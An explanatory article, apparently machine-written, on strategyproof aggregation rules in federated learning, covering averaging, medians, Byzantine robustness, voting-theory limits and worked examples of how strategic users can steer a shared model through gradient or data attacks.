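# Strategyproof aggregation in collaborative learning

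## How a shared model is built from users' reports

Strategyproof aggregation draws on machine learning and social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies voting rules. It concerns models that many people or organisations train together. A model here is a list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a sentence or a patient record, into an output. Each participant, or user, computes a vector (also a list of numbers) from their own data and sends it to a central server. The server combines these vectors into one using a function called an aggregation rule. Training produces a final parameter vector, called the global model. Users may disagree about what the global model should be, and a user can misreport their vector to pull the model towards the one they prefer. A rule is strategyproof if no user can ever do better by misreporting than by reporting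 honestly.

### One round of training

Most training of this kind follows a scheme called federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it at Google with mobile phones in mind. They wanted models to learn from what people type and photograph without anyone collecting that material, so the data stay on the phone and only updates to the model travel. Hospitals use the same scheme for patient records, with far fewer users. In FLamby, a benchmark built on seven real healthcare datasets, each federation has between two and six institutions, as Malkani (2026) notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*

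A round in its simplest form has three steps.

1. The server sends the current global model w to the users, or to a random sample of them.
2. Each user k measures how badly w does on their own data (the loss) and computes the gradient gₖ, the direction in which a change of parameters raises that loss fastest. The user sends gₖ to the server.
3. The server averages the gradients, giving user k the weight pₖ, and moves a small step of size η against the average. The new global model is w − η Σ pₖgₖ.

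Once the users' reports have been combined, the next round begins. In the Google design, the weight pₖ on user k's report is that user's share of all the training examples. Rules that treat users as voters give everyone the same weight.

Users can also send models in place of gradients. User k takes the step locally and sends the resulting local model, wₖ = w − ηgₖ. Because the weights add up to 1, the average of these local models is Σ pₖwₖ = w − η Σ pₖgₖ, which is the model the server would have computed from the gradients. McMahan and colleagues started from this identity and let each user take many local steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. The identity no longer holds with many local steps, because after the first step each user computes gradients at a different point.

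In the extreme case of this family, there is only one round, in which every user fits a local model completely and submits it, and the server aggregates once. Much of the theory of strategic users assumes this form, where n vectors are combined into one. Whatever the number of rounds, the aggregation step can be changed without changing the rest. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) kept the users' local computation and replaced the server's average with an approximate geometric median (defined below), which required three times as much communication. In the paper's setting, a cryptographic protocol protects privacy by letting the server see only the aggregate, so the server cannot inspect a suspicious report.

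A user can misreport at several points in the round. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes attacks by what the user makes up. In a data attack, the user invents examples or labels but does every calculation correctly. In a model attack, the user submits a crafted local model, and in a gradient attack, a crafted update in each round. The server is more likely to notice a gradient attack, although it looks the most dangerous because the user can adapt it to what they observe during training. A user running a data attack can hand over the entire dataset and prove that the computation was correct.

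### Three rules and the distances behind them

Three aggregation rules recur throughout the subject. Each takes the reports x₁, …, xₙ and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to them, but each measures distance differently.

If the total is the sum of squared distances, Σ‖z − xₖ‖², it is smallest when z is the mean of the reports, because setting the derivative to zero gives Σ(z − xₖ) = 0, and the mean is the only solution. Each report contributes to the derivative in proportion to its distance from z, so a distant report has a strong influence on the result.

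If the Euclidean distances are not squared, the total becomes Σ‖z − xₖ‖, and the z that minimises it is the geometric median. The gradient of each term is now a vector of length 1, however far xₖ is from z. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) describe the result as an equilibrium in which every voter pulls with one unit of force and the pulls cancel. They regard this as a fairness principle.

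The coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of the gaps in each parameter, Σₖ Σᵢ |zᵢ − xₖᵢ|, where k runs over the reports and i over the parameters. Each term involves only one parameter, so each parameter can be solved separately. Raising zᵢ slightly adds that amount to its distance from every report below it and subtracts the same amount from its distance to every report above it. The total is therefore smallest where as many reports lie above as below, which is the ordinary median. Kundu, Wynter and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning*, write both medians as minimisers in this way and get the average by using the squared distance in the same formula.

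The rules give different outcomes even with only two parameters. The table shows each rule's outcome and its score on all three totals when three users report (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6).

| Rule | Outcome | Sum of squared distances | Sum of Euclidean distances | Sum of coordinate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (2, 2) | **48** | 11.77 | 16 |
| Geometric median | (1.27, 1.27) | 51.2 | **11.59** | 14.5 |
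| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0) | 72 | 12 | **12** |

The coordinate-wise median equals one user's report here because 0 is the middle value in both columns, yet its total Euclidean distance is only about 4% above the minimum. Gravin and Jia (2026), in *L1 versus L2 Clustering*, cite a proof that this distance is never more than about 55% above the minimum, however many parameters there are. The geometric median does worse when judged by coordinate gaps, where its total can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters.

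Whether distances are squared matters more than which of the two medians is used. Gravin and Jia illustrate this with points on a line, where the two medians coincide. Their example has 10,000 points at −1, 10,000 at 0 and 10 at 100, with two centres to place. Minimising plain distance puts the centres at −1 and 0 and leaves the 10 points at 100 far from either centre. Minimising squared distance gives those 10 their own centre and makes the other 20,000 share one, which may or may not be a defect, depending on who the 10 are.

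All of this assumes that the distance between two models' parameter vectors measures how different the models are. For neural networks that is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. When the networks started from different random parameters, averaging them produced a bad model, although the two were about equally good. The average performed better than either network when both started from the same parameters. Averaging works in federated training because every round starts from a shared model.

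### Users who disagree

In much of machine learning, users' data are noisy measurements of the same truth, and averaging them reduces the noise. But in content moderation, users can disagree about the right answer itself. Suppose a social network lets its members jointly train the filter that decides which comments to remove. One member would remove a comment that another finds merely rude, and no measurement will settle who is right.

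Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, measured such disagreement in removal decisions by 16,221 US respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Comparing people who had judged the same comments, they estimated the chance of demanding removal at 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men, and at 0.39 for Asian, 0.35 for Black and 0.33 for Hispanic respondents. These gaps are modest, but they still affect the aggregated outcome. When the share of men among simulated moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity as perceived by women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

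Careless labelling might explain some of the disagreement between annotators, though probably not most of it. HateXplain is a collection of posts that three people each marked as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the three annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The annotators also highlighted the words on which they based their labels. Among posts where the only dispute was between "hateful" and "offensive", 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels marked substantially the same words. They drew the line between the two labels in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to rule out some error.

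The theory represents each user's view as a preferred model, the parameter vector they want the global model to have. For the filter, these parameters might set how heavily slurs count, or how severe a comment must be before the filter removes it. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) describe setting such parameters as a vote in many dimensions. An honest user labels comments as their preferred model would. A strategic user reports whatever brings the global model closest to their preferred model, usually measured by Euclidean distance. The analysis assumes that strategic users know everything other users have reported. Few real users know that much, but the assumption makes the guarantee hold in the worst case.

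A dissatisfied user might also leave. Strategyproofness doesn't cover this case, because it takes participation as given and concerns only whether users report truthfully. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) addresses the problem with a method that chooses users' weights at random from a set of candidates, so that each user can expect enough benefit to stay.

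### Strategic users and Byzantine users

An older and larger literature covers users who may report anything, with no assumption about their goal. These users are called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that fail in arbitrary ways. A Byzantine user may be a broken sensor or a saboteur.

Byzantine-robust aggregation aims to recover what the honest users would have produced alone. Of n users, f are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) divides the squared distance between an aggregation rule's output and the average of the n − f honest reports by the honest reports' mean squared distance from that average. The rule's robustness coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible reports and all choices of who is honest. A rule is robust if its coefficient is finite.

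If f of n users are Byzantine, no rule can be robust unless honest users are a majority, and no rule can have a robustness coefficient below f/(n − 2f). With five users, this lower bound is 1/3 if one is Byzantine and 2 if two are. The guarantee also depends on how much honest users differ, which the literature calls heterogeneity. The more they differ, the further a robust rule's output may be from their average without breaking the guarantee, and they differ a lot on contested matters such as moderation.

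In strategic analysis, every user may be goal-directed, so there may be no honest majority to protect. A lie succeeds if it brings the outcome closer to the liar's own preferred model. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue in *Strategyproof Learning* that such users are the more common kind, since activists, companies and politicians all gain from steering what platforms promote. They cite the billions of fake accounts that Facebook has removed, which are good evidence that people want to manipulate platforms but weaker evidence of how often authentic users distort their reports.

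Strategyproofness and robustness to Byzantine users do not imply each other. A rule that ignores all reports and always outputs zero is strategyproof because lying changes nothing, but its output can be arbitrarily far from the honest average. The geometric median withstands any minority of Byzantine users, but a user can still sometimes gain by lying.

Whether honest users send similar reports matters most in practice for how the server treats outliers. If most reports are honest and similar, a report far from the rest is suspect, and the server can protect the model by discounting it. If honest users differ, the server can mistake a correct gradient from someone with unusual data for a Byzantine one, as *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) observes. Malkani measured the effect in hospital federations with no attacker present. On heart-disease records, the coordinate-wise median cut the influence of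 the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients, to about half of an equal share. On skin images, it did the same to the largest centre, which held 53.4% of the data. Both sites' updates lay far from the others'. Accuracy on the skin images was 44.3% with the median and 49.6% with plain averaging, while on the heart records the median did slightly better than averaging. These were small linear models with four to six hospitals, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

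*FUSE* (2026) reports that a crude filter, which rejects updates by their length, threw out between 22.2% and 35.7% of the honest submissions from users whom the current model served worst. The paper's own method rejected at most 9.7% of them and caught more of the attackers, so a server can often do better than treating every unusual report as hostile. The server still has to decide which reports to drop, and Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that dropping outliers in a political dispute amounts to silencing minorities.

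### Five users and one parameter

The simplest case that shows these tensions has one parameter. Suppose it is the severity score above which the filter removes a comment, and five users prefer values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The fifth user would keep many comments that the others want removed.

If all five report honestly, the average is 17/5 = 3.4. The median is 3, with two users on either side, and because there is only one parameter, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are also 3. A server looking for one Byzantine user would suspect the 7 first. The 7 might come from a vandal, from someone who prefers 5 and is exaggerating, or from a member who sincerely thinks the filter should remove very little. The server can't distinguish these cases from the reports alone, because the five numbers are the same in each.

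## What it means for a learning algorithm to be strategyproof

A server that cannot tell whether a user's report of 7 is honest or exaggerated can still choose an aggregation rule under which users gain nothing by exaggerating. To check whether a rule has this property, one compares the outcome a user gets by reporting honestly with the best outcome the same user could get by lying.

### Reported vectors

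Write t for a user's preferred model, s for what they report instead, θ for the reports of all the other users, and Vote for the aggregation rule. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the rule α-strategyproof if

‖Vote(t, θ) − t‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖Vote(s, θ) − t‖ for every θ, t and s.

The left side is the distance between the outcome and the user's preferred model after an honest report, and the distance on the right is the same measure after a lie. The strategic gain is the honest distance divided by the distance under the best lie, and it is at most 1 + α. With α = 0.5, a user whose honest report leaves the outcome 3 away from their preferred model cannot get it closer than 2 by lying. With α = 0, no lie brings the outcome any closer, so the rule is simply strategyproof.

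This condition is strong because it must hold for every θ. Honesty has to be a user's best choice whatever the others report, even if they all lie, so the user has no reason to guess what the others will do. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues allow α above zero because a small gain may not be worth the effort and risk of lying. The user has to find out what others reported, work out the best lie and risk exposure. The gain is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the units of the parameters, but it can be large even when the lie hardly changes the outcome. For example, a lie that cuts the distance from 0.02 to 0.001 has a strategic gain of 20.

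The formula can also account for users who care about some parameters more than others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues replace each distance ‖x‖ with ‖Sx‖, where S is a matrix of the user's priorities. If S triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, an error of 1 in the first parameter matters as much as an error of 3 in the second.

At the opposite extreme, a rule is arbitrarily manipulable if, for any θ and any t, some report s makes the outcome exactly t. The average is such a rule. In the example with preferred values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, the fifth user can make the average 35/5 = 7 by reporting 25. That lie reduces the distance to zero, so no value of α is large enough.

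A rule can also be neither α-strategyproof nor arbitrarily manipulable. With an even number of users, the median is usually defined as the midpoint of the two middle reports. Suppose three users report 1, 2 and 4, and a fourth prefers 2.5. An honest report gives 2.25, while a report of 3 gives exactly 2.5, so the strategic gain is infinite. But the fourth user can only move the outcome between 1.5 and 3. The economist Hervé Moulin's 1980 remedy amounts to adding a fictitious voter with a fixed report, which makes the number of reports odd. In two or more dimensions, the geometric median is also neither α-strategyproof nor arbitrarily manipulable, even with an odd number of users.

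### Reported data

Most people can label comments but could not write down their preferred model, so Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *Strategyproof Learning*, define strategyproofness in terms of the datasets users submit. An honest user answers randomly drawn queries, possibly with some noise, while a strategic user may submit any dataset.

Let D be the honest dataset, D′ a crafted one, D₋ the other users' datasets, and ρ the global model that the algorithm learns. The algorithm is α-strategyproof if, for any small error ε and any small probability δ, there is a number of queries I with the following property. Whenever the user honestly answers at least I random queries, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

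‖ρ(D, D₋) − t‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖ρ(D′, D₋) − t‖ + ε for every D′.

The honest dataset has to be large because a small one may not accurately reflect what the user wants. Suppose a user prefers the value 3, but a handful of noisy answers point to 3.4. The user could do better by submitting cleaner answers that point to 3, and the definition would count this as a profitable lie even though it conveys the user's view more accurately. Users with few examples also have less influence on the global model in Licchavi, the learning system for which Farhadkhani and colleagues wrote the definition. Comparing ten honest answers with ten thousand crafted ones would therefore partly measure the effect of submitting more answers.

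More data helps only if the algorithm makes use of it. Farhadkhani and colleagues, in their paper on data poisoning, call an algorithm locally PAC* (for "probably approximately correct") if, once a user has given enough honest answers, it recovers that user's preferred model to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of answers needed may depend on other users' data, so someone who floods the system can raise it. The strategyproofness results for Licchavi assume a stronger version, in which the same number is enough whatever the others submit. Under this version, submitting data is essentially equivalent to submitting a model, and the strategyproofness condition no longer involves ε and δ and takes the same form as the one for vectors.

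The definition guarantees nothing for a user who answers only twenty questions. This is a limitation because Farhadkhani and colleagues expect voters to provide too little data when a model has many parameters.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, deal with noise differently. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards what they prefer. A labeler chooses which preferences to express before the random labels are drawn, and the definition compares averages over those draws. Labelers cannot change individual labels afterwards, so correcting an unlucky label never counts as manipulation. The guarantee requires no minimum amount of data, but it holds only on average and may fail for a particular set of labels.

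Some systems learn a personal model for each user alongside the global one, so a strategic user could target either. Farhadkhani and colleagues call an algorithm global-targeted strategyproof if a user cannot bring the global model closer to their preferred model by lying, and user-targeted strategyproof if lying cannot bring any chosen user's personal model closer to that preferred model. For example, a member who wants a laxer filter for the whole network would target the global model, while a company that wants its products recommended to one group of customers would target those customers' personal models.

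### Weaker guarantees, and groups

Full strategyproofness must hold for every possible set of reports from the other users, including very unlikely ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues relax this by assuming that the other users' reports are drawn independently from one probability distribution. A rule is asymptotically α-strategyproof if, with enough other users, it is very likely that no combination of preferred model and lie gives a strategic gain noticeably above 1 + α. The geometric median meets this condition, with an α that depends on the distribution. Lying may still bring a large gain for rare sets of reports, and a federation of five hospitals may be too small for the guarantee to apply. The other users need not be honest, because the distribution describes what they report, but they must act independently, so the guarantee does not cover coordinated campaigns.

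Kleine Buening and colleagues use another relaxation, which is additive. They call an algorithm ε-strategyproof if no lie can raise a labeler's expected utility by more than ε compared with honesty, whatever data the others provide. Utility is how well the trained model does by the labeler's own standards. On an additive scale, the benefit of a lie that cuts a distance from 0.02 to 0.001 is negligible, while the benefit of one that cuts it from 100 to 60 is large, even though its strategic gain is only 1.67. The drawback is that ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the utilities.

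Work on payments mostly uses a Bayesian notion of strategyproofness. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) defines a user's utility as the value of the final model to them minus what they pay. Its protocol is ε-Bayesian incentive compatible if, when everyone else sends honest gradients, no strategy gives a user more than ε more expected utility than honesty. The expectation is over the random examples that users draw during training. The guarantee doesn't apply if some users already lie. It also allows a lie to produce large gains in a few runs, provided the average gain stays small, whereas the asymptotic notion limits how often large gains occur.

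Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, acknowledge that the Bayesian notion is weaker than dominant-strategy honesty and give two reasons for using it. First, users in their setting exchange models with neighbours, without a server, and the paper cites earlier results that the stronger property is unattainable unless a central authority can see everyone's true information. Second, Chen and Wang want payments between users to sum to zero, which is generally impossible under the stronger property. The first reason does not apply to ordinary federated learning, which has a server.

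In both papers, the basic model also limits how users can lie. A user can scale up their gradient and add random noise, but cannot send an arbitrary vector. Chakarov and colleagues extend their results to some changes of direction, provided the false gradient still points broadly the same way as the true one. The vector definition has no such restriction.

A limit on the gain from lying still allows large lies. A user who is almost indifferent between honesty and a huge distortion might choose the distortion, which would make the model worse. Chakarov and colleagues therefore add a requirement called approximately truthful reporting, under which a user's best strategy must be close to honesty when the others are honest. The expected squared error from scaling can be at most ε², and the added noise can have size at most ε.

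None of these definitions covers users who lie together. A rule is group strategyproof if no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting. The ordinary median of one parameter has this property, but the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof only against individuals. For the three users who prefer (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). Neither the second nor the third user can gain by misreporting alone. But if both report (3, 3), the outcome moves to (3, 3), which is 4.24 from each one's preferred model instead of 6. Strategyproofness against individuals may therefore offer little protection on a platform where one person can run many accounts.

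### Why the full property is rare

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that few voting rules are strategyproof. Suppose a rule picks one winner from three or more candidates without using randomness, voters may rank the candidates in any order, and every candidate can win under some set of rankings. The rule is then strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

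In an election decided by first choices, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. In one example, three voters put B first, three put C first, and a seventh ranks A, then B, then C, with ties going to C. If the seventh voter honestly votes for A, C wins, but if they vote for B, whom they prefer to C, B wins. Majority voting between two candidates avoids this problem because the only possible lie is a vote for the candidate one likes less. Adding randomness helps little with more candidates. As Farhadkhani and colleagues recount in *Strategyproof Learning*, Gibbard later proved that the only strategyproof rule that treats all candidates alike and elects any unanimous favourite is to pick a voter at random and elect that voter's first choice.

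Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the theorem to learning by turning any election into a training problem in which the candidates are actions the model could take. A strategyproof training algorithm would then yield a strategyproof voting rule, so in the worst case it must either follow one fixed labeler's preferences or choose between two fixed actions.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters might hold any ranking, so it does not apply when users' preferences are restricted to single-peaked ones. Preferences are single-peaked if a user has one favourite outcome and likes others less the further they lie from it in any given direction. Of the six ways to rank three points on a line, this excludes the two that put the middle point last. A user who judges models by their distance from a preferred model has single-peaked preferences.

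The median is then strategyproof in one dimension. When four users report 1, 2, 3 and 4, the fifth can only produce outcomes between 2 and 3, which is their achievable set. An honest report gives the point in that set closest to the fifth user's preferred value, so a user who prefers 7 gets 3 and can't do better by misreporting. But if the fifth user likes 7 best and still prefers 2 to 3, perhaps because a moderately strict filter seems arbitrary to them, their preferences have a second peak and they gain by reporting 2.

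With more parameters, few rules are strategyproof even when users' preferences are single-peaked. For two parameters and users who judge by Euclidean distance, Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that only generalised forms of the coordinate-wise median are strategyproof, continuous and impartial between users. For neural networks, single-peakedness is a doubtful assumption. McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of two digit-reading networks, and the result performed worse than either, so a user who only wants digits read correctly has two peaks on the line between the two networks' parameters.

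### Measuring a lie in honest votes

Almost every voting rule can be manipulated, so it is useful to measure by how much. This is hard to do with rankings, which do not show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* by asking how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would do at least as well for that voter as their best lie. They developed the measure for elections with a finite list of candidates.

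A rule is k-augmentation strategyproof if adding k copies of a voter's honest ballot always gives that voter an outcome at least as good as any lie would. With k = 0, this is ordinary strategyproofness. The rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest k for which this condition holds at k and at every larger number of copies. The definition includes larger numbers because adding more copies can make the outcome worse for the voter. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, can behave this way. Berker and colleagues construct an election under this rule in which a few copies help the voter, more copies produce the voter's worst outcome, and still more help again.

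Here is one of their examples with 13 voters and four candidates.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, then 2, 1 and 0 to the rest. When everyone votes honestly, D wins with 27 points to C's 26. The voter in the first row likes D least and can elect C by falsely ranking C first, which raises C to 28. Two extra honest copies of that voter's ballot would have the same effect, since each gives C one point and D none. Instant runoff also elects D under honest voting and C after the same lie, but the voter needs 12 honest copies to guarantee an equally good result regardless of how ties are broken.

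For m candidates, the Borda count's leverage is m − 2, however many people vote. Suppose a voter prefers X to W, and lying makes X win instead of W. The honest ballot already gives X at least one point more than W, and no ballot can give X more than m − 1 points more. The lie therefore gains X at most m − 2 points on W, so with the honest ballot X was at most m − 2 points behind W, and no further behind anyone else. Each extra copy of the honest ballot gains X at least one point on every candidate the voter likes less than X. After m − 2 copies, X has at least drawn level with all of them, and a short further argument settles the ties.

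Leverage under other rules grows with the number of voters. With n voters, it is (n − 1)/2, rounded up, under plurality, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, and it can reach n − 1 under instant runoff. In an election with 10,001 voters and four candidates, a single lie can be worth 5,000 honest votes under plurality and 10,000 under instant runoff, but never more than 2 under Borda. Berker and colleagues also quantify the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by proving that, with m candidates, no rule that treats voters equally and gives every candidate some way to win can guarantee a leverage below m − 2 for every number of voters.

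A rule with low leverage may still give voters frequent chances to lie. Berker and colleagues note that several studies of how often voters can manipulate a rule rank Borda worse than other rules. Their results also do not extend to groups of voters.

The Borda result has little bearing on parameter vectors, where there are infinitely many possible outcomes and m − 2 is no limit. But the underlying comparison still makes sense, especially where a user's weight grows with the number of examples they supply, because supplying more honest data can then increase their influence. In the five-user example, k extra honest copies of the 7 leave the average 18/(5 + k) away from 7. That distance never reaches zero, so under averaging no number of honest copies matches the effect of the single lie of 25.

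## Averaging, which one user can control

Averaging is the default rule in federated learning, and one user who knows the total of the other reports can make it produce any outcome. Let S be the sum of the other n − 1 reports and t the strategic user's preferred model. If this user reports s, the average is (S + s)/n, and it equals t when

s = nt − S.

In the five-user example, the other four users report 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, so the user who wants an average of 7 reports 5 × 7 − 10 = 25. With more parameters, the formula applies to each one separately. Weighting the average doesn't help, because a user with weight p can divide the required correction by p. A user with a small weight has to tell a bigger lie but has the same control. El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit the result to a 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on Byzantine users.

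The exaggeration needed to move the average to t grows with the number of users. If m is the mean of the other reports, then s − t = (n − 1)(t − m), which is 4 × 4.5 = 18 in the example. With a million users, shifting the average by 1 takes an exaggeration of about a million. A server could reject reports outside a fixed range, which would reduce the gain from lying but not eliminate it. If reports must be between 0 and 10, the fifth user can still move the average from 3.4 to 4 by reporting 10.

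The outcome is also unstable when two users are strategic. Suppose the user who prefers 1 responds to the report of 25 by reporting −29, which lowers the average to 1. The fifth user must then report 55 to get their preferred average, the first user responds with −59, and so on. No pair of reports satisfies both users, so without a limit on reports they keep exaggerating more.

### A personal model for each user

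An autocomplete system might train a local model for each user alongside the global one, to suit each person's writing while still learning from everyone. Farhadkhani and colleagues, in their paper on data poisoning, study systems that minimise

Σ Lₖ(wₖ) + λ Σ ‖ρ − wₖ‖²,

where wₖ is user k's local model, Lₖ measures how badly it fits that user's data, and ρ is the global model. The second sum is a penalty for differences between local models and the global one. A very large λ forces them all to be equal, which gives ordinary federated learning with a single model.

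The global model ρ appears only in the penalty. Given the local models, the best ρ minimises the sum of squared distances to them, so it is the mean of the local models. A strategic user can therefore control ρ as they would an ordinary average.

The required lie may even be smaller, because the other local models move towards the global one. If users 1 to 4 have abundant data, their local models stay near 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fifth user still needs a local model of 25. But if their data pull their local models only as strongly as the penalty does, each model settles halfway between its user's own value and ρ. With ρ at 7, these models are 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, which add up to 19, so the fifth user needs a local model of only 35 − 19 = 16.

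Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider an unsquared penalty, λ‖ρ − wₖ‖, which resists this control because it caps the length of each user's gradient at λ.

### Cancelling the other users' pull

The formula for s requires the sum of the other reports, which a server may keep secret. But when training takes many rounds, a user can work out the sum from the global models that the server sends to everyone. Farhadkhani and colleagues call the resulting attack the counter-gradient attack.

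In round r, each honest user sends the gradient of their own penalty term, 2λ(ρᵣ − wₖ). Let Gᵣ be the sum of these gradients and gᵣ the strategic user's gradient. The server takes a step of size η:

ρᵣ₊₁ = ρᵣ − η(Gᵣ + gᵣ).

The strategic user then does two calculations in each round.

1. From the last change in the global model, the user infers what the others sent: Gᵣ₋₁ = (ρᵣ₋₁ − ρᵣ)/η − gᵣ₋₁.
2. The user assumes that the others will send the same total again and chooses the gradient that would then move the global model exactly to t: gᵣ = (ρᵣ − t)/η − Gᵣ₋₁.

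Substituting this choice into the server's update gives

ρᵣ₊₁ = t − η(Gᵣ − Gᵣ₋₁).

The attack therefore misses its target only by the step size times the change in the others' total gradient since the previous round.

The next table shows the attack on the five-user example, with local models fixed at 1, 2, 3 and 4, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.05. Training starts from the honest average, and in the first round the strategic user assumes the others send nothing.

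| Round | Global model | Others' total gradient | Strategic user's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.60 | −72.00 |
| 2 | 6.82 | 17.28 | −7.20 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 15.26 | −30.96 |
| 4 | 7.10 | 18.40 | −13.25 |
| 5 | 6.84 | 17.37 | −21.54 |
| Limit | 7 | 18 | −18 |

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the attack always reaches its target under the squared penalty if four conditions hold. The loss must be convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. It must also be smooth, meaning that the others' total gradient changes by at most L times the distance the global model moves. Honest users must fully refit their local models in each round. Finally, the step size must be constant and at most 1/(3L). Each movement of the global model is then at most a third of the previous two movements combined. The movements therefore shrink towards zero, so the others'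 total gradient settles and the error goes to zero.

To carry out the attack, a user needs to know only the step size, the two latest global models and their own target. The worst-case analysis makes the stronger assumption that strategic users know everything that others report. The user must also be free to send any vector, because scaling up an honest gradient would not generally cancel the effect of the others' reports.

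### Why data attacks reach the same outcomes

Critics have called gradient attacks unrealistic because the machines that compute the gradients often belong to trusted organisations. Many platforms also collect the data and do all the calculations themselves, so users have no gradient to falsify. The main theorem by Farhadkhani and colleagues weakens this objection. It applies when every user's loss is convex, the step size is constant, the penalty is squared or unsquared, and the system is locally PAC*.

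Being locally PAC* means that enough honest answers from a user let the system recover that user's preferred model. Without this property, active users might never get a model that suits them.

Under these conditions, the following holds for any target t when the other users' data is fixed. A strategic user has a convergent gradient attack that brings the global model to t if and only if, for every ε > 0, some dataset from that user brings the global model within ε of t. Which targets are reachable depends on the penalty. Under the squared penalty a user can reach any target, while under the unsquared penalty both gradient and data attacks can reach only a limited set.

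The proof uses model attacks as an intermediate step. When a gradient attack converges, the strategic user ends up sending the same gradient g in every round, and the global model settles at a point ρ where g cancels the others' total. The user can reach the same point by submitting a fixed local model whose penalty has gradient g at ρ. With the squared penalty, that model is ρ − g/(2λ). In the table's example, it is 7 + 18 = 25, the same lie that the simple formula gave. Convexity ensures that training can settle at only one point, so submitting this model leads back to ρ.

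To turn the model attack into a data attack, the user answers many random queries as the false model would. The system cannot distinguish these answers from those of an honest user who prefers that model, so the local PAC* property ensures that the system learns a model very close to the false one. The remaining error hardly affects the global model. Outside any small region around the intended outcome, the total loss exceeds its minimum by at least some fixed gap. With enough answers, the error changes the penalty by less than a third of that gap, which is too little to move the minimum outside the region.

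The reverse direction is easier, because a user who has crafted a successful dataset can submit the local model that training would have fitted to it, and then compute gradients from that model as an honest user would.

The property that lets the system serve honest users therefore also lets it learn a false model. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes that, in this setting, protecting training against poisoned data is as hard as protecting gradient aggregation.

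### When a system learns what its users want

To show that real systems can be locally PAC*, Farhadkhani and colleagues use a condition on the loss called gradient-PAC*. Suppose a user with preferred model t gives I honest answers. The condition requires that, with probability approaching 1 as I grows, every possible local model w satisfies

(w − t) · ∇L(w) ≥ A·I·min(‖w − t‖, ‖w − t‖²) − B·I^γ·‖w − t‖,

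where A and B are positive constants and γ is below 1. When the left side is positive, the gradient points away from t, so a step against it brings w closer to t. The first term on the right represents the signal in the answers and grows in proportion to their number. The second represents noise and grows more slowly.

The penalty also pulls the local model away from t, but the strength of this pull stays below some fixed E however many answers the user gives. At the end of training, the pull of the data and the pull of the penalty cancel. Let d be the remaining distance between the local model and t. Once d is below 1, the condition gives

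d ≤ (B·I^γ + E)/(A·I),

which shrinks to zero as I grows.

Linear regression, which predicts a number, and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, both satisfy the condition when the queries vary in every direction and the noise is well behaved. The proof also requires each user's loss to be the sum of the losses on their examples. If it were the average, adding examples would not increase the loss's weight relative to the penalty.

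Switching from a sum to an average would give honest users a less accurate model. Farhadkhani and colleagues compared the two on images of clothing after randomising 60% of the training labels. One user had 60,000 images, and ten others had 10 each. With a linear classifier, the global model's accuracy was 80% when the loss was a sum and 55% when it was an average.

The theory generally does not cover deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the parameter vector but not what the network computes, so a user has no unique preferred model. The loss is also not convex. The theory does apply if training freezes every layer except the last, because fitting the last layer is then a linear or logistic regression on the features from the earlier layers. In a data attack on such a network, the attacker must also find real inputs that produce the desired features.

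### Tests from 2022 onwards

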